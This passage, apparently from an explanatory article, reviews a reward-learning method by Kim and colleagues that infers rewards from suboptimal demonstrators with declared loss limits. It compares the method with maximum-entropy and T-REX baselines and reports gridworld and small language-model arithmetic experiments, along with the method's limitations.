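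$$\text{Loss}(\tilde r,d_k)=\text{Loss}(\tilde r,d^*)+(\tilde r-r')\cdot(d^*-d_k)+\text{Loss}(r',d_k)>\delta+0+(\varepsilon_k-\delta)=\varepsilon_k,$$

so $\tilde r$ breaks the demonstrator's limit and drops out of the set. If this works for every such $\tilde r$, the gap is at most $\delta$.

This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, and meeting it can't bring the gap to zero if every declared limit is above zero. No demonstrator loses anything under a reward that is equal everywhere. If a small share of any wrong reward is mixed in, each demonstrator loses only a little, so the mixture stays within the limits. If every limit is at least 0.1, the mixture can contain 10 per cent of the wrong reward, and the gap is at least a tenth of what the optimal policy would lose under that reward alone.

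### Where the other methods stay wrong

Kim and colleagues construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error even though the first guarantee makes the gap arbitrarily small. In the maximum-entropy case, one good demonstrator nearly always picks the better of two options, and many bad ones always pick the worse. Twenty-seven bad demonstrators are enough to make the worse option look better by at least 0.5, even if the good demonstrator's rationality parameter is 10 and theirs is 1. They don't affect the feasible-set method, because a declared limit of 1 rules nothing out.

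The ranking example, slightly simplified, has three options and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always picks the best option, two always pick the second-best and the fourth always picks the worst. T-REX learns only that each of the first three demonstrators beats the fourth. Because the second-best option wins two of these comparisons and the best option wins one, T-REX assigns all the reward to the second-best.

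However, the two methods receive different information in this example. The feasible-set method's input includes the first demonstrator's loss of zero, which identifies that demonstrator as optimal. If T-REX also receives the two missing comparisons, in which the best option beats the second-best, it assigns all the reward to the best option. The example shows that a ranking method can fail when its comparisons are correct but incomplete, which is a weaker objection than a failure with a full ranking.

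### Portals and arithmetic

The main experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move an agent to another cell. In one series, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the next knew two, up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other series, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others'. Every demonstrator had a declared limit of 0.1. The table gives the loss of the optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

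| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, 1 demonstrator | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasing knowledge, 20 demonstrators | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, 1 demonstrator | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each, 20 demonstrators | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more interesting because no demonstrator there came close to optimal. Maximum entropy hardly improved because it fitted the average behaviour, and on average 19 demonstrators ignored each portal. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking method, which they say performed worse than both and needs an ordering that these demonstrators don't have.

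A reward that is equal everywhere would score a perfect zero on this measure, so a low score does not show that a planner using the learned reward would find the portals.

To avoid such empty rewards, the method picks the reward in the set that maximizes the margin by which the demonstrators outperform a baseline policy known to be worse. This choice probably explains much of the result, because the constraints alone leave a very large set of rewards. The grid has 2,000 state-action pairs, and any reward that gives no pair more than 0.1 satisfies every constraint, whatever the demonstrators did.

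The baseline matters even more in the language-model experiment. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic questions that require a chain of up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. With one demonstrator, the trained model in 64 per cent of comparisons scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With five, this rose to 75 per cent. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing, because it had learned from demonstrators who mostly wrote "unknown".

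The baseline here wrote "unknown" for every tool, so the demonstrators differed from it only where they were right, and subtracting its behaviour from theirs left only correct calls. Real people also make mistakes that a baseline does not, and the same subtraction would treat those mistakes as behaviour the reward favours.

### Where the limits come from

The declared limits are measured in units of the reward the observer is trying to find. To know that taking the treat loses at most 1.24 in reward, the observer must already know that the meal is worth at most 4. Outside evidence, such as a trainee's test results or a driver's arrival times, may sometimes help, but only if it measures what the person cares about.

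A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward without any warning, while one that is too generous rules out little. If the observer assumes that the treat-taker loses at most 0.5, the meal can be worth at most 3.09, and nothing in the person's behaviour contradicts this. Kim and colleagues name unknown limits as a weakness of their method and suggest starting with generous values, then tightening them while checking how well the constraints hold and how the reward performs on validation data. Checking performance requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad.
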